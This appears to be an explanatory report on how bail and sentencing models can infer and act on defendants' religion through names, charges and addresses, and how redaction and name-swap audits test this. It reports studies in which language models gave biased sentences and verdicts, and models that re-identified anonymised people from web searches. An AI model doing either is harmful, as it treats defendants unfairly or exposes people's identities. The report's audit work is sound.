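A case file with no entry for religion can still suggest it through the defendant's name and the alleged offence. For example, Mohammad is a common Muslim name. Many Hindus hold cows sacred, so people accused of killing one are probably more often Muslim than Hindu.

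Girhepuje and colleagues generated these keywords automatically with topic modelling, a method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. It produced 85 topics, and each case's five keywords came from the two topics that best matched it. "Mohammad" may be the name of a victim or witness, or just a typical word for the topic. If it is typical of the topic, a Muslim name appears next to cow slaughter only because the two often occur together. Another model then assigned crime themes based on the keywords. It assigned murder, perhaps because of the word for slaughter.

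### How two weak clues make a strong one

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 defendants belong to a religious group, a base rate of 20%. All the figures in this example are invented. The files contain no names, but they do contain two clues:

- **Neighbourhood:** 40% of the group live in a certain neighbourhood, compared with 10% of the others, so this clue is four times likelier in the group.
- **Charge:** 30% of the group face a certain charge, compared with 5% of the others, so this clue is six times likelier in the group.

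The odds that a defendant belongs to the group start at 200 to 800, or 0.25. Each clue multiplies them:

0.25 × 4 × 6 = 6

Odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of six in seven, or about 86%. Counting people gives the same answer.

| Invented figures | In the group | Others | Share in the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All defendants | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Live in the neighbourhood | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Live there and face the charge | 24 | 4 | 86% |

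The multiplication works only if the clues are independent within each group. Members who live in the neighbourhood must be as likely to face the charge as members who live elsewhere, and the same must hold for non-members. This fails if the police enforce the law only in that neighbourhood. All 100 people who face the charge (60 members and 40 others) would then live there, so the address would add no information beyond the charge. The correct probability of membership would be 60%, and multiplying by both clues would give an estimate that is far too high. Dependence can also make the estimate too low. If 24 members but only one non-member had both the address and the charge, the correct probability would be 96%.

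A trained model does not have to assume independence. A decision tree can split defendants by address and then by charge, and use the outcomes of those with both features. But only 28 of the 1,000 defendants have both, a small sample to learn from. The other 176 members of the group are harder to recognise.

### Using religion without naming it

A bail model would not normally calculate the 86%. Suppose judges refuse bail to 60% of the group and 40% of everyone else, whatever their address or charge. They then refuse 44% of defendants overall, but about 16 of the 28 people with both clues, or 57%.

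A model trained on these rulings would learn that people with this address and this charge have a 57% chance of refusal. The whole difference between 57% and 44% comes from religion, because the judges in the example ignored the address and the charge. The model has no column for religion and never produces a religious label, so searching its code for the word "religion" would find nothing.

### Inferring religion from South Asian names

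Researchers have studied names more than any other clue. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2020), in *It's All in the Name*, used a 2006 survey of 115,180 rural households in 17 Indian states, in which people gave their religion, their own name and the name of a parent or spouse. They trained several classifiers on 70% of the households, used 15% to adjust them and tested them on the remaining 17,207.

The classifiers used short sequences of letters instead of looking up whole names, so they could handle names absent from their training data. Muslim names in South Asia come mostly from Arabic, Persian and Turkish, and contain more of the letters F, Q and Z. P and V are rarer in them because Classical Arabic lacks those sounds. The ending "-uddin" suggests a Muslim name, while "Dev", from the Sanskrit for god, suggests a non-Muslim one.

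The table shows how many members of each religion the best classifier recognised.

| Religion | Households tested | From one name | With a relative's name |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hindu | 14,540 | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| Muslim | 1,570 | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| Sikh | 551 | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Buddhist | 73 | 67.1% | 71.2% |
| Christian | 421 | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Jain | 52 | 42.3% | 48.1% |

When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's classifier used both a person's name and a parent's name, about 97% of the people it labelled Muslim were Muslim. Court papers in India usually identify the accused by a parent's name too, so a bail model may well have both. When the classifier mislabelled Sikhs, Buddhists, Christians or Jains, it usually labelled them Hindu. Their names often share linguistic roots with Hindu names, and Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi suggest that many Christian converts kept their Hindu names. An audit of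 courts that infers religion from names could therefore count members of these minorities as Hindu.

The classifier did worse on a second set of 20,000 heads of household in Uttar Pradesh, whose recorded names were much shorter. It found 81% of the Muslims from one name and 89% from two. The two researchers had labelled these people by reading the names, and agreed on 99.9% of them. The test therefore measures how well the classifier matches an informed reader, who may also be wrong about a person's faith.

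More recent work gives similar results for separating Hindu from non-Hindu names. *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026) classified 1,000 Indian names this way and got 957 right. Of the 235 people it labelled non-Hindu, 29 were Hindu.

Language models can infer religion from names without special training. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested Google's Gemini on the names of about 3.7 million Lebanese voters, whose sect the electoral register records. Gemini correctly identified the sect of 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters, who have distinctive names, but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other sects.

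Caste follows the same pattern. When Gemini sorted Indians into four official caste categories, it was right for 75.3% of landowners in Bihar but only 57.7% of village council heads in Rajasthan. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) attributes this gap to naming customs, since many people in Bihar have caste-specific surnames. Gemini also distinguished Scheduled Caste members of parliament from Scheduled Tribe members with 99.2% accuracy. This is weaker evidence that it can infer caste, because its training data may have included information about these 131 politicians.

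A developer can't assume that names reveal religion or caste equally well everywhere. Names could make it easy for a bail model to treat Muslims and Hindus differently in one state, but give it much less information about caste in another.

### Religion in the rest of the text

Removing names from a case file leaves the narrative, which may still reveal a person's religion. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first broad study of whether language models can infer personal traits from what people write, found that they could do so on a scale that was impossible before and that anonymising the text did little to prevent it.

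*Beyond PII* (2025) finds that tools that remove names and cities handle indirect clues poorly, such as a landmark that reveals the city. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), which lists religion among the traits at risk, infers that the writer of a short post lives in Qatar from mentions of traffic, the price of karak (a strong, milky tea) and a mall that was crowded "before Maghrib". Maghrib is the Muslim sunset prayer, so the post is also a clue to the writer's religion, though possibly a weak one, since people of other faiths in Qatar could use the prayer to tell the time.

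It is harder to say how often models infer religion correctly. In *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026), a model that saw only a user's question correctly guessed a trait in the user's profile 55% of the time. That figure covers six kinds of trait, including religion, occupation and location. The model also chose from a set of plausible answers, so some of its correct guesses were due to luck.

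*AMBEDKAR* (2025) is closer to the Indian case. It blanks out the names of religions and castes in news passages and asks a model to fill them in. In one passage, a community in Uttar Pradesh protests against cuts to job quotas, and the model fills the blank with "Dalit", a term for castes once treated as untouchable. The paper calls the share of blanks a model fills correctly its "bias score". A high score could also mean that the rest of the passage reveals the missing name, which a court would need to know if it wanted to redact its files.

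None of these texts is a court file. A judge or clerk writes the judgment, so it omits most of the defendant's own vocabulary. But it may contain addresses, relatives and places that a careful internet user would leave out.

### Working out who the defendant is

Someone who can identify the defendant in an anonymised ruling can often look up their religion. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tested whether language models could identify people in such rulings, with the help of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which knew the real names. Across 7,673 rulings from 2019, the models identified one person.

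The models were much better at identifying people when given the right newspaper articles. Nyffenegger and colleagues linked seven rulings to news coverage by hand, then gave GPT-4 a summary of each ruling and the most relevant passages from a collection of about 1,700 articles. It identified five of the seven people but gave the full name of only one. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cited the Swiss study as evidence that the current risk was low for well-anonymised rulings.

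That conclusion now looks out of date, because models can search for the articles themselves. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that takes an online profile with the names removed and searches the web for the person behind it. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested this approach on 822 invented interviews based on real people. The five best systems identified 47% to 48% of them. Masking names and other specific terms gave little protection. In a sample of interviews that the models had identified, at least one model still identified 85.3% after masking.

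These people were easy to identify because they had promoted themselves on Reddit and linked to their own pages. In a separate test on 1,250 real interviews, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. An ordinary bail defendant may have left few traces online, but one whose arrest made the news is at greater risk of being identified.

The experiment also shows why a tester shouldn't rely on a model's answers alone. When Wen and Li told the models to protect privacy, many stopped giving names. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already found it while searching.

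### Testing for leakage

To find out whether redacted files still reveal religion, a tester can train a second classifier to recover it:

1. Collect files from defendants whose religion is known from another source, such as a survey.
2. Remove the names and any other clues that the court plans to hide.
3. Train the classifier on some of the redacted files, with the true religion as the answer.
4. Test it on the remaining files and compare the result with guessing.

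Accuracy can be misleading when testing whether a classifier can infer religion from case files. If 80% of the defendants are Hindu, a classifier with 82% accuracy barely beats always answering "Hindu". Testers therefore often report AUC, the chance that the classifier rates a random file from inside the group as more likely to belong to it than a random file from outside. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1, however common the group is.

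A classifier that sees only the charge may be a fairer comparison. A judge has to know the charge, so we cannot reasonably expect redaction to lower the AUC below that classifier's.

A tester can run the same test on a language model's internal representation, the long list of numbers the model converts a text into before it makes a prediction. The tester trains the second classifier to predict religion from those numbers. If it succeeds, the information is available to the model, but the model may not be using it. To find out whether it is, the tester has to change or remove the information and see whether the model's prediction changes, for example with a name-swap test.

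### The first race-blind charging study

Criminal justice researchers have used leakage tests on race in real police reports. The decision at stake was whether to charge someone with a crime, which comes before most bail and sentencing decisions. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Justice*, wrote software for the district attorney's office in a large American county. It masked five kinds of information:

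- mentions of race
- some physical descriptions, including hair and eye colour
- names and nicknames
- locations, including streets and neighbourhoods
- the names of police officers, because a prosecutor might remember where they worked

The software replaced each item with a label such as "Victim 1", so a prosecutor could still follow who did what. It also had to recognise that "Black male" reveals race while "black jacket" does not. On 30 reports that a researcher had redacted by hand, it masked 97% of what it should have, and 93% of its redactions were correct.

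A prosecutor read the redacted report and recorded a provisional decision. A day or two later, the same prosecutor read the full file, made the final decision and had to explain any change.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues then tested whether a suspect's race could still be inferred from about 400 redacted reports. They trained models to predict whether a case involved a Black suspect, and asked a member of their team to try the same.

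| Who guessed, and from what | AUC |
|---|---:|
| Model, from the charge alone | 0.63 |
| Person, from one redacted report at a time | 0.65 |
| Person, choosing between two redacted reports | 0.70 |
| Model, from redacted reports and basic case details | 0.75 |
| Model, from everything except recorded race | 0.92 |

Redaction removed much of the information about race, but the model still detected clues that the person missed. An experienced prosecutor might notice them too. This difference between the model and the person matters for bail prediction, where a model would process the redacted file.

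The blind reviews had no clear effect on charging. Prosecutors charged 57% of the cases that had a blind review and 52% of those that did not. The researchers found no statistically significant gap after adjusting for differences between the cases. They had expected this because they had found little sign of racial bias in the office's earlier decisions. Cases were not assigned fully at random, since supervisors could move them and prosecutors could skip the blind review.

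### California's requirement and its results so far

California made race-blind charging compulsory from January 2025. The Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging, 24-TC-07* (2026), a ruling on who pays for the work, sets out the steps:

1. The prosecutor's office removes direct means of identifying the race of suspects, victims and witnesses, at least from the narrative part of the police report.
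2. A prosecutor who does not know the hidden facts decides whether to charge the case, but does not choose specific charges.
3. The case then goes to a full review with all the evidence, unredacted.
4. If the two decisions differ, the office records the change and the reason for it.
5. The office also records why any case could not go through the blind review.

Law360 reported in July 2025 that San Francisco had not started because it needed an estimated $1.4 million for software and staff. In August 2026 the commission voted 6–0 that the state must reimburse local prosecutors for most of the new work.

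Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) report on the first year in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*. Of the state's 58 counties, 29 said they used bc2, the same team's newer program, which uses a language model. Another 17 used something else, five said they were not complying, and seven did not reply. Prosecutors used bc2 to review at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

Contra Costa County sent 17,933 cases through blind review but completed only 14,967. When prosecutors there could not do a blind review, the most common reason was that they already knew about the case or had seen identifying information. The second most common reason was missed redactions.

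The state requires offices to hide race, ethnicity, skin colour and people's names. Walia and colleagues tested bc2 on 1,067 police reports from across the country and found that 3.3% still contained at least one of these. General-purpose tools did much worse. OpenAI's Privacy Filter left at least one name in 66.6% of the reports, so a court that used such a tool to hide religion would often fail to remove names, which can suggest a person's religion.

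Walia and colleagues also asked whether the state's list of details to hide is long enough. They had a language model rate the racial clues in 1,445 reports under headings such as names, neighbourhood, clothing, language and religious practice. The researchers used these ratings to predict whether the arrested person was non-white, first with all the ratings and then without those for details a given rule would hide. They compared people within the same county, because a prosecutor always knows the county.

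| Information left in the report | AUC within a county |
|---|---:|
| Everything | 0.821 |
| What remains under the state's rule | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2 | 0.627 |
| Only basics, such as the alleged offence | 0.529 |

bc2 does better than the state's rule because it also hides locations, hairstyles and eye colour. The extra deletions closed 43.1% of the gap between the state's rule and the basics. The test assumes that each rule is carried out perfectly, and the team was judging its own product. Still, the finding that addresses and landmarks reveal race counts against the state's rule whichever program an office uses.

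A leakage test can also miss clues. Walia and colleagues tried a second method that converted whole unredacted reports into numbers, and it reached an AUC of only 0.673. The first method had scored 0.821 on reports with the same information, so the reports did contain clues, and the second probably had too few reports to learn them. A court that ran only the second test might wrongly conclude that its files revealed little.

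Nobody has yet published evidence that the law makes charging fairer. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023) is the registration of a randomised trial that planned to assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to blind or ordinary review. The main aim was to test whether blind review narrows the difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that a trial had finished, but did not give the results.

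A rule designed to hide religion would need a different list of details to remove than the one bc2 uses. bc2 would probably delete a mosque's name because the mosque is a landmark, but it does not target a remark that the suspect was fasting for Ramadan. Some clues have to stay because they are part of the accusation. A prosecutor or judge handling a cow slaughter case has to know that it concerns a cow, and in Uttar Pradesh that alone may suggest the defendant's religion.

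## Do prediction models treat defendants of different religions differently?

Some models do in experiments, but the evidence is thin and the direction of the effect varies. In a study of Hindi bail cases, swapping Hindu and Muslim names sometimes changed a model's prediction substantially. When researchers asked language models to sentence Chinese defendants, the defendant's religion had no clear effect in most models, and the few models it did affect differed in which defendants they sentenced more harshly. Both experiments altered the files of existing cases, so they don't show how often a system would refuse bail to real Hindus or Muslims. The largest study of human judges in India found almost no favouritism towards defendants of the judge's own religion, but that doesn't rule out a bias that all judges share.

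### Swapping names in Hindi bail cases

Girhepuje and colleagues drew their 10,000 Uttar Pradesh cases at random from a collection of more than 900,000 Hindi legal documents. Courts had refused bail in 64% of these cases. The researchers used the facts and both sides' arguments from each document but left out the judge's summary because it might reveal the result. They trained a decision tree to predict the ruling from each case's five keywords and two crime themes.

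The name-swap test used cases whose keywords included a recognisably Hindu or Muslim name, such as Kishore or Salim. The researchers recorded the decision tree's predicted probability that the court would refuse bail, replaced the name with one from the other religion, and recorded the probability again. They call the difference between the two probabilities the fairness gap.

| Type of case | Fairness gap |
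|---|---:|
| Theft | 0.48 |
| Dowry | 0.38 |
| Murder | 0.071 |
| Drugs | 0.054 |
| Overall | 0.237 |

A gap of 0.48 is very large for a single word. For example, it would raise a defendant's predicted chance of refusal from 30% to 78%. The name mattered much less in murder and drugs cases, perhaps because the charge already determined most of the predictions.

These gaps do not show which religion the tree treated worse. To find out, Girhepuje and colleagues ran a second test on a few murder and dowry cases. (Dowry cases concern demands for money or goods from a bride's family, and sometimes the bride's death.) They replaced the name in each case with other Hindu names and other Muslim names, one at a time, and counted how often the prediction changed.

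The published results cover 11 murder cases in which the tree had predicted that the court would refuse bail. In total, Hindu names changed the prediction to bail 69 times and Muslim names 53 times, and the researchers concluded that the tree favoured Hindus. In three dowry cases, the tree had predicted bail. Hindu names changed the prediction to refusal 22 times and Muslim names 13 times, which the researchers interpreted as a bias against Hindus.

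Both results could also be explained by the researchers trying more Hindu names than Muslim names. Hindu names produced more changes each time, and the paper does not report how many names of each religion were tried. If the researchers tried, to use invented figures, 20 Hindu names and 15 Muslim names in every case, then Hindu names changed 31% of the murder predictions and Muslim names 32%, and the apparent advantage for Hindus disappears. A difference would remain for the dowry predictions, 37% against 29%, but it would be based on three cases.

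The counts also suggest that the tree's predictions depended on particular names as well as on religion. In all 14 cases, names from both religions changed the prediction at least once, so some changes must have come from replacing a name with another of the same religion. The paper doesn't explain how words were converted into numbers for the tree. If the words were simply numbered in a list, the tree could have separated two names because of their positions in it.

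There are other reasons for caution. The name among a case's keywords may not have been the defendant's. The paper reports no accuracy figure for the tree, and a program that always predicted refusal would have been right 64% of the time. All the cases came from one state, where Hindus are the majority, and the researchers suggest that the larger number of Hindu cases could have skewed what the tree learned. They also say their results are not evidence of bias in India's courts.

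The study shows that a name can change the forecast of a model trained on Indian bail cases, sometimes drastically. It is much weaker evidence that such models are biased against Muslims, or that a better model would behave the same way.

### Why a name swap does not measure demographic parity

Girhepuje and colleagues describe their gap as a departure from demographic parity, which they define as

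P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1)

Here Ŷ is the model's prediction and A is the defendant's religion. The equation compares two groups of real people, who have their own charges and criminal records. A name swap changes only the defendant's name, not the charge or record. The two methods can give completely different results, as two invented models show. Each makes predictions for 100 Hindus and 100 Muslims.

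The first model ignores names and refuses bail in every cow slaughter case, but in no others. Ten of the Hindus and 50 of the Muslims face that charge. The second model refuses bail to everyone charged with robbery and to Muslims charged with theft. Among the Hindus, 40 are charged with robbery and 60 with theft. Among the Muslims, 20 are charged with robbery, 20 with theft and 60 with fraud.

| Invented model | Hindus refused | Muslims refused | Predictions a name swap would change |
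|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuses all cow slaughter cases | 10% | 50% | 0 of 200 |
| Refuses all robbery cases, and Muslims charged with theft | 40% | 40% | 80 of 200 |

The first model falls far short of demographic parity but passes the name-swap test. The second satisfies demographic parity even though it explicitly penalises Muslims charged with theft. A lawyer would probably challenge the second as direct discrimination, and might challenge the first as indirect discrimination. The 0.237 figure in the Hindi study indicates whether the tree's predictions changed with defendants' names. A model could score zero on this measure and still refuse bail to far more Muslims than Hindus.

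### Language models as Chinese judges

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on sentencing. They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and listed 65 characteristics, which they call labels, that should not normally affect a sentence. These describe the defendant, the victim, the lawyers, the judge and the procedure, including whether the court broadcast the trial online. The labels have 161 possible values in total, and the researchers wrote a version of every case for each value. The resulting dataset, JudiFair, contains 177,100 versions.

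The versions testing religion differed only in a sentence saying that the defendant was a Muslim, a Buddhist, a Christian or an atheist. The prompt told the language model to act as a judge proficient in Chinese law and to give the defendant's sentence in months. The model received each version separately, so it could not compare them. For some characteristics, the researchers left out crimes where that characteristic is legally relevant. When testing occupation, for example, they left out corruption cases because only officials can commit some of those offences.

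They then used regression to compare the versions of each case. The outcome was the natural logarithm of one plus the sentence in months, so small coefficients are close to percentage changes. For the model LFM 7B, the coefficient for Islam compared with atheism was −0.05. The model therefore gave Muslims sentences about 5% shorter than it gave atheists in the same cases, or about 57 months instead of 60.

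The table shows the coefficients for the defendant's religion in 12 of the models. A negative number means a shorter sentence than for an atheist. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant, even at a lenient 10% threshold.

| Model | Muslim | Buddhist | Christian |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LFM 7B | −0.050 | −0.055 | −0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | −0.031 | – |
| Glm 4 Flash | +0.011 | +0.013 | – |
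| Phi 4 | +0.022 | – | – |
| Glm 4 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | – | – | – |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | – | – | – |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | – | – | – |
| Mistral Small 3 | – | – | – |
| Mistral NeMo | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | – | – | – |

Eight of the 12 models showed no clear effect. Two gave Muslims slightly longer sentences than atheists, by about 1% and 2%, and one gave them shorter sentences. LFM 7B treated all three religions similarly, favouring Christians over Muslims by only about 2%, so its results look more like severity towards atheists than leniency towards Muslims.

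Some of these effects may be chance. Seven of the table's 36 comparisons look significant at a 10% threshold, but three or four normally would even if religion had no effect on any model's predictions. Three of the seven come from LFM 7B and share the same baseline, so an unusual set of sentences for atheists would affect all three.

Another drawback of the comparison with atheism is that few case files declare that a defendant is an atheist, and Hu and colleagues did not report what happened when the file said nothing about religion. A model might react to the unusual statement itself. Real judgments in China don't record the judge's religion, which could help explain why it sometimes had a larger effect than the defendant's. Mistral Small 3 gave sentences about 9% longer when the judge was a Muslim instead of an atheist, while Nova Micro gave sentences about 10% shorter.

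Ethnicity had larger effects than religion. When the defendant was described as belonging to an ethnic minority instead of the Han majority, six of the 12 models predicted shorter sentences, by as much as 13%, and two predicted longer ones. Most Muslims in China belong to ethnic minorities such as the Hui and the Uyghurs, so a real file that revealed a defendant's religion would often reveal their ethnicity too. The experiment changed only one label at a time, so it does not show their combined effect.

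Hu and colleagues conclude that the models were severely unfair overall. Of the 15 models in their main analysis, 14 responded to more labels than chance could plausibly explain. But this conclusion covers many labels, from the defendant's savings to the level of the court, so it is not a finding about religion in particular.

The paper also says that the models' biases tended to mirror those of human judges, and gives lighter sentences for women as an example. Its appendix does not support that example well. The defendant's sex affected the predictions of nine of the 12 models, and six of those nine predicted longer sentences for women than for men.

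### Accuracy, randomness and bias in JudiFair

The models were poor at predicting what the courts had decided. Their predicted sentences differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average, and the average error ranged from 46 months for the best model to 111 for the worst. The average error was 219% of the real sentence. A prediction can't be more than 100% too low, so many of the predicted sentences must have been far too long.

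A court would have good reason to reject these models even if religion did not affect their predictions. An error of 65 months matters far more to an individual defendant than a three-month difference due to religion. The smaller effect could still add up if a court used the same model for thousands of people and the effect always disadvantaged the same group.

More accurate models tended to show more biases. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model picks up unfair patterns as it gets better at predicting real rulings. The explanation is plausible, but their evidence for it depends heavily on one model, LFM 40B, which had by far the largest errors and showed bias on only 12 labels, the fewest of any model. Across all 15 models, the correlation between average error and the number of biased labels is −0.70. Leaving out LFM 40B weakens it to −0.42, which could easily be chance with only 14 models.

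Inaccurate models might also look less biased because random variation in their answers makes a small, steady bias harder to detect. LFM 40B, for example, often gave different sentences for different versions of a case, with little pattern to the changes. When the researchers raised the models' temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, the models became less consistent and fewer biases reached statistical significance. A developer could therefore make a model look fairer by making it more erratic, but this would not help defendants.

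The paper reports results for 16 models in all. Its main analysis covers 15 because DeepSeek V3 ran only at the higher temperature, and its comparison between the two temperatures covers 12.

Its figures for inconsistency, the share of cases in which the sentence changed when a label changed, are harder to reconcile. The text gives the average as "over 15%" and then as about 18%, but the results for the 15 models average 20.6%. The lower figures may be left over from drafts that covered fewer models. The average is 17.9% without LFM 40B, and 15.0% without both LFM 40B and DeepSeek R1 32B.

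A third measure in the paper, "imbalanced inaccuracy", compares the sentence a model predicted for each version of a case with the sentence the real defendant received. LFM 7B's error was about two months smaller in the Muslim versions than in the atheist ones. But the real defendants in the Muslim versions were usually not Muslim, with one line added to the file to say they were, so the result does not show how accurately the model would predict sentences for actual Muslims.

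All 16 models came out between January 2024 and January 2025, and most were small. The researchers found no sign that newer models were fairer, but one year of releases is little evidence about later models. There appears to be no published test of the leading 2026 models that varies a defendant's religion or caste in a bail or sentencing case.

### Do Indian judges favour defendants of their own religion?

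Knowing how human judges behave would help determine whether a model is to blame for its bias. In *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary*, Ash, Asher and colleagues (2023) studied more than five million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018. They used a neural network to infer the religion and sex of judges and defendants from their names. Indian courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so Hindu and Muslim judges should receive similar cases. This let the researchers check whether defendants did better when the judge shared their religion or sex.

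Research on in-group bias in Indian courts found none overall. The estimated effects were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out even effects much smaller than those in most earlier studies of other courts. Girhepuje and colleagues cite this research as having revealed in-group bias, which is misleading about its main result.

The confusion may come from exceptions in some versions of the paper. *In-group bias in the Indian Judiciary* (2021) reported limited bias in some settings where identity was especially prominent. The 2023 version reported a small religious bias during Ramadan and a bias when the judge and defendant shared a rare surname, which can indicate the same caste. The abstract of the later journal article reports no effect of shared religion or sex, even in settings where identity might matter most. Descriptions also differ on the number of cases. *Measuring Gender and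 Religious Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (2022) refers to more than 80 million legal records, while the five million figure covers criminal cases.

A finding of no in-group bias is narrower than it sounds, as these invented acquittal rates show:

| Invented figures | Hindu defendants acquitted | Muslim defendants acquitted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hindu judges | 30% | 25% |
| Muslim judges | 34% | 29% |

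Muslim judges are more lenient with everyone, but Muslim defendants are five percentage points less likely than Hindu defendants to be acquitted, whatever the judge's religion. The in-group effect is therefore zero. The gap might come from a prejudice that all the judges share, from the police bringing weaker or stronger cases against Muslims, or from differences in the alleged crimes. Random assignment can't separate these explanations because it makes cases comparable across judges, but not across defendants' religions.

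A model trained on such rulings would predict almost no better if its data included whether the judge and defendant shared a religion. It could still learn to predict fewer acquittals for Muslims. Ash and colleagues therefore provide good evidence against one source of bias in training data, but they do not rule out others.

### Reacting to dialect without a stated identity

JudiFair stated the defendant's religion outright. A model may have learned to ignore such statements but still react to subtler clues. The best-known evidence for this concerns race and dialect in the United States.

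*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on short texts written in either African American English or standard American English. The texts did not mention the writer's race. In one experiment, the models had to convict or acquit the writer of an unspecified crime, with the text as the only evidence. They convicted 68.7% of the writers who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In another, the models had to sentence a writer who had committed murder to either life in prison or death. They chose death for 27.7% of the writers who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

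The choices were artificial, since no court would convict someone because of an unrelated social media post. But the experiment shows how a model might pass a test that states a person's race and still treat people differently because of how they write. When asked directly about Black people, the newer models gave much more favourable answers than their responses to the dialect would suggest.

Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on religion in court files. A tester could rewrite a defendant's statement with more words from Urdu or from Sanskrit, without changing its meaning. This would mainly test the effect of language, and religion only indirectly, since some Hindus speak Urdu.

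### What name-swap tests can miss

A name-swap test works only if the model receives names as input. If a developer removes names from every file, swapping them cannot change a prediction, even if the model treats religious groups differently based on addresses and charges. The model will always pass, so the result doesn't show whether it uses other data as a proxy for religion.

Even when the model sees names, the rest of the file still points to the original religion. If a test changes Mohammad to Kishore in a case about an arrest outside a mosque, the file still mentions the mosque. If the model had relied mainly on the mosque, the test would understate the influence of religion. The altered file might also be so unusual that the model's prediction would be weak evidence about ordinary cases. Swapping every clue at once avoids a contradictory file, but some clues are part of the accusation,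 so changing them changes the case.

Names can suggest a person's caste, class, age and home region as well as their religion. If a tester compared a Muslim name common among labourers with a Hindu surname common among landowners, a difference in the predictions might be due to class rather than religion. Testers can reduce this problem by using many names from each religion and matching them as closely as possible on the other traits.

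They also need to know how often predictions change for no good reason. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero. Suppose a tester ran the same set of bail cases in three ways, with these invented results:

| What the tester changed | Predictions that changed |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 8% |
| One Muslim name for another | 12% |
| A Muslim name for a Hindu name | 17% |

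Reporting only the last figure would exaggerate the effect of religion. Eight points of it are random variation and four come from changing any name at all, which leaves about five that may be due to religion. The tester would then have to check the direction of the changes. If half went from bail to refusal and half from refusal to bail, the model would be unreliable without consistently favouring either religion.

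Changing the name on a defendant's file to one associated with another religion cannot show whether a risk tool's prediction was correct. The tool could give the file the same score under any name and still wrongly label Muslims as high risk more often than Hindus, for example because police arrest Muslims more readily and the tool counts arrests. To detect this, an auditor would need to know real defendants' religions and what they did after release.

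## Does leaving an attribute out make predictions fairer, and what accuracy is lost?

Whether leaving an attribute out makes predictions fairer depends on why the attribute helps to predict the outcome. If two groups behave differently, a score that ignores the difference will be wrong about both, with a larger error for the smaller group. If judges or police have treated one group worse, leaving the attribute out removes only some of that bias, because other inputs still reflect it. In studies of American defendants, none of which measured religion, leaving out race alone reduced accuracy a little, while leaving out everything correlated with race reduced it a lot.

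### A blind score that overstates women's risk

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of men and 30% of women with a certain criminal record reoffend, and that 80% of the defendants with that record are men. A score that leaves out sex gives all of them the same risk, which is the average:

0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 30% = 46%

| Invented figures | Share who reoffend | Blind score | Error |
|---|---:|---:|---|
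| Men | 50% | 46% | 4 points too low |
| Women | 30% | 46% | 16 points too high |

The blind score is right on average because the errors for the 80 men and 20 women cancel out. Each group's error equals the gap in risk between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of defendants, so a blind score overstates risk most for a small, low-risk group. If a religious minority made up 10% of defendants and reoffended less than others, a blind score would overstate its members' risk by 90% of the gap, unless other inputs revealed their religion.

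The Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), an American tool that does not count sex, has made this kind of error with real women. Federal probation officers use it to decide how closely to supervise people after a conviction. Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp tested it in 2016 on 14,310 federal offenders, and Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises their results. Among people rated "moderate" risk (scores of 10 to 12), the chance of a new arrest was 52% for men and 37% for women. Men were 1.53 times as likely as women with the same score to have a new arrest of any kind, and 2.27 times as likely to have one for a violent crime.

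The PCRA still ranked women well against other women, and men against other men, but the same score corresponded to a different risk for each sex. A probation office could correct this without changing the questionnaire by reading a score of 11, for example, as one risk for a woman and another for a man. This would still use sex, and it is unsettled in the United States whether a sentencing court could lawfully do the same.

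The three researchers called their study one of the first of its kind and warned that the result might not hold for state offenders or other tools. New America's *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform* provides some support, reporting that women in Broward County, Florida, were significantly less likely to be rearrested than men with similar characteristics. No replication from 2025 or 2026 is well known. In March 2026, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still cited the 2016 study as their evidence that ignoring sex can harm women.

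A tool can include an attribute and still make inaccurate predictions for some groups. The PCRA counts age, yet it overestimated rearrest among people aged 41 or over and underestimated it among those aged 25 or under, according to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment Research Compendium* (2018). One possible reason is that the tool gives age too few points, which would have a similar but smaller effect than leaving age out.

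### A district that stands in for religion

Now suppose that the difference between two groups comes from the judges. In this invented example, past judges refused bail to 60% of one religion's members and 40% of everyone else, in cases that were otherwise alike. Members make up 70% of the defendants in one district and 10% elsewhere. A developer removes religion, keeps the district and trains a model to predict the rulings. The refusal rates it learns are:

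- **In the district:** 0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 40% = 54%
- **Elsewhere:** 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 40% = 42%

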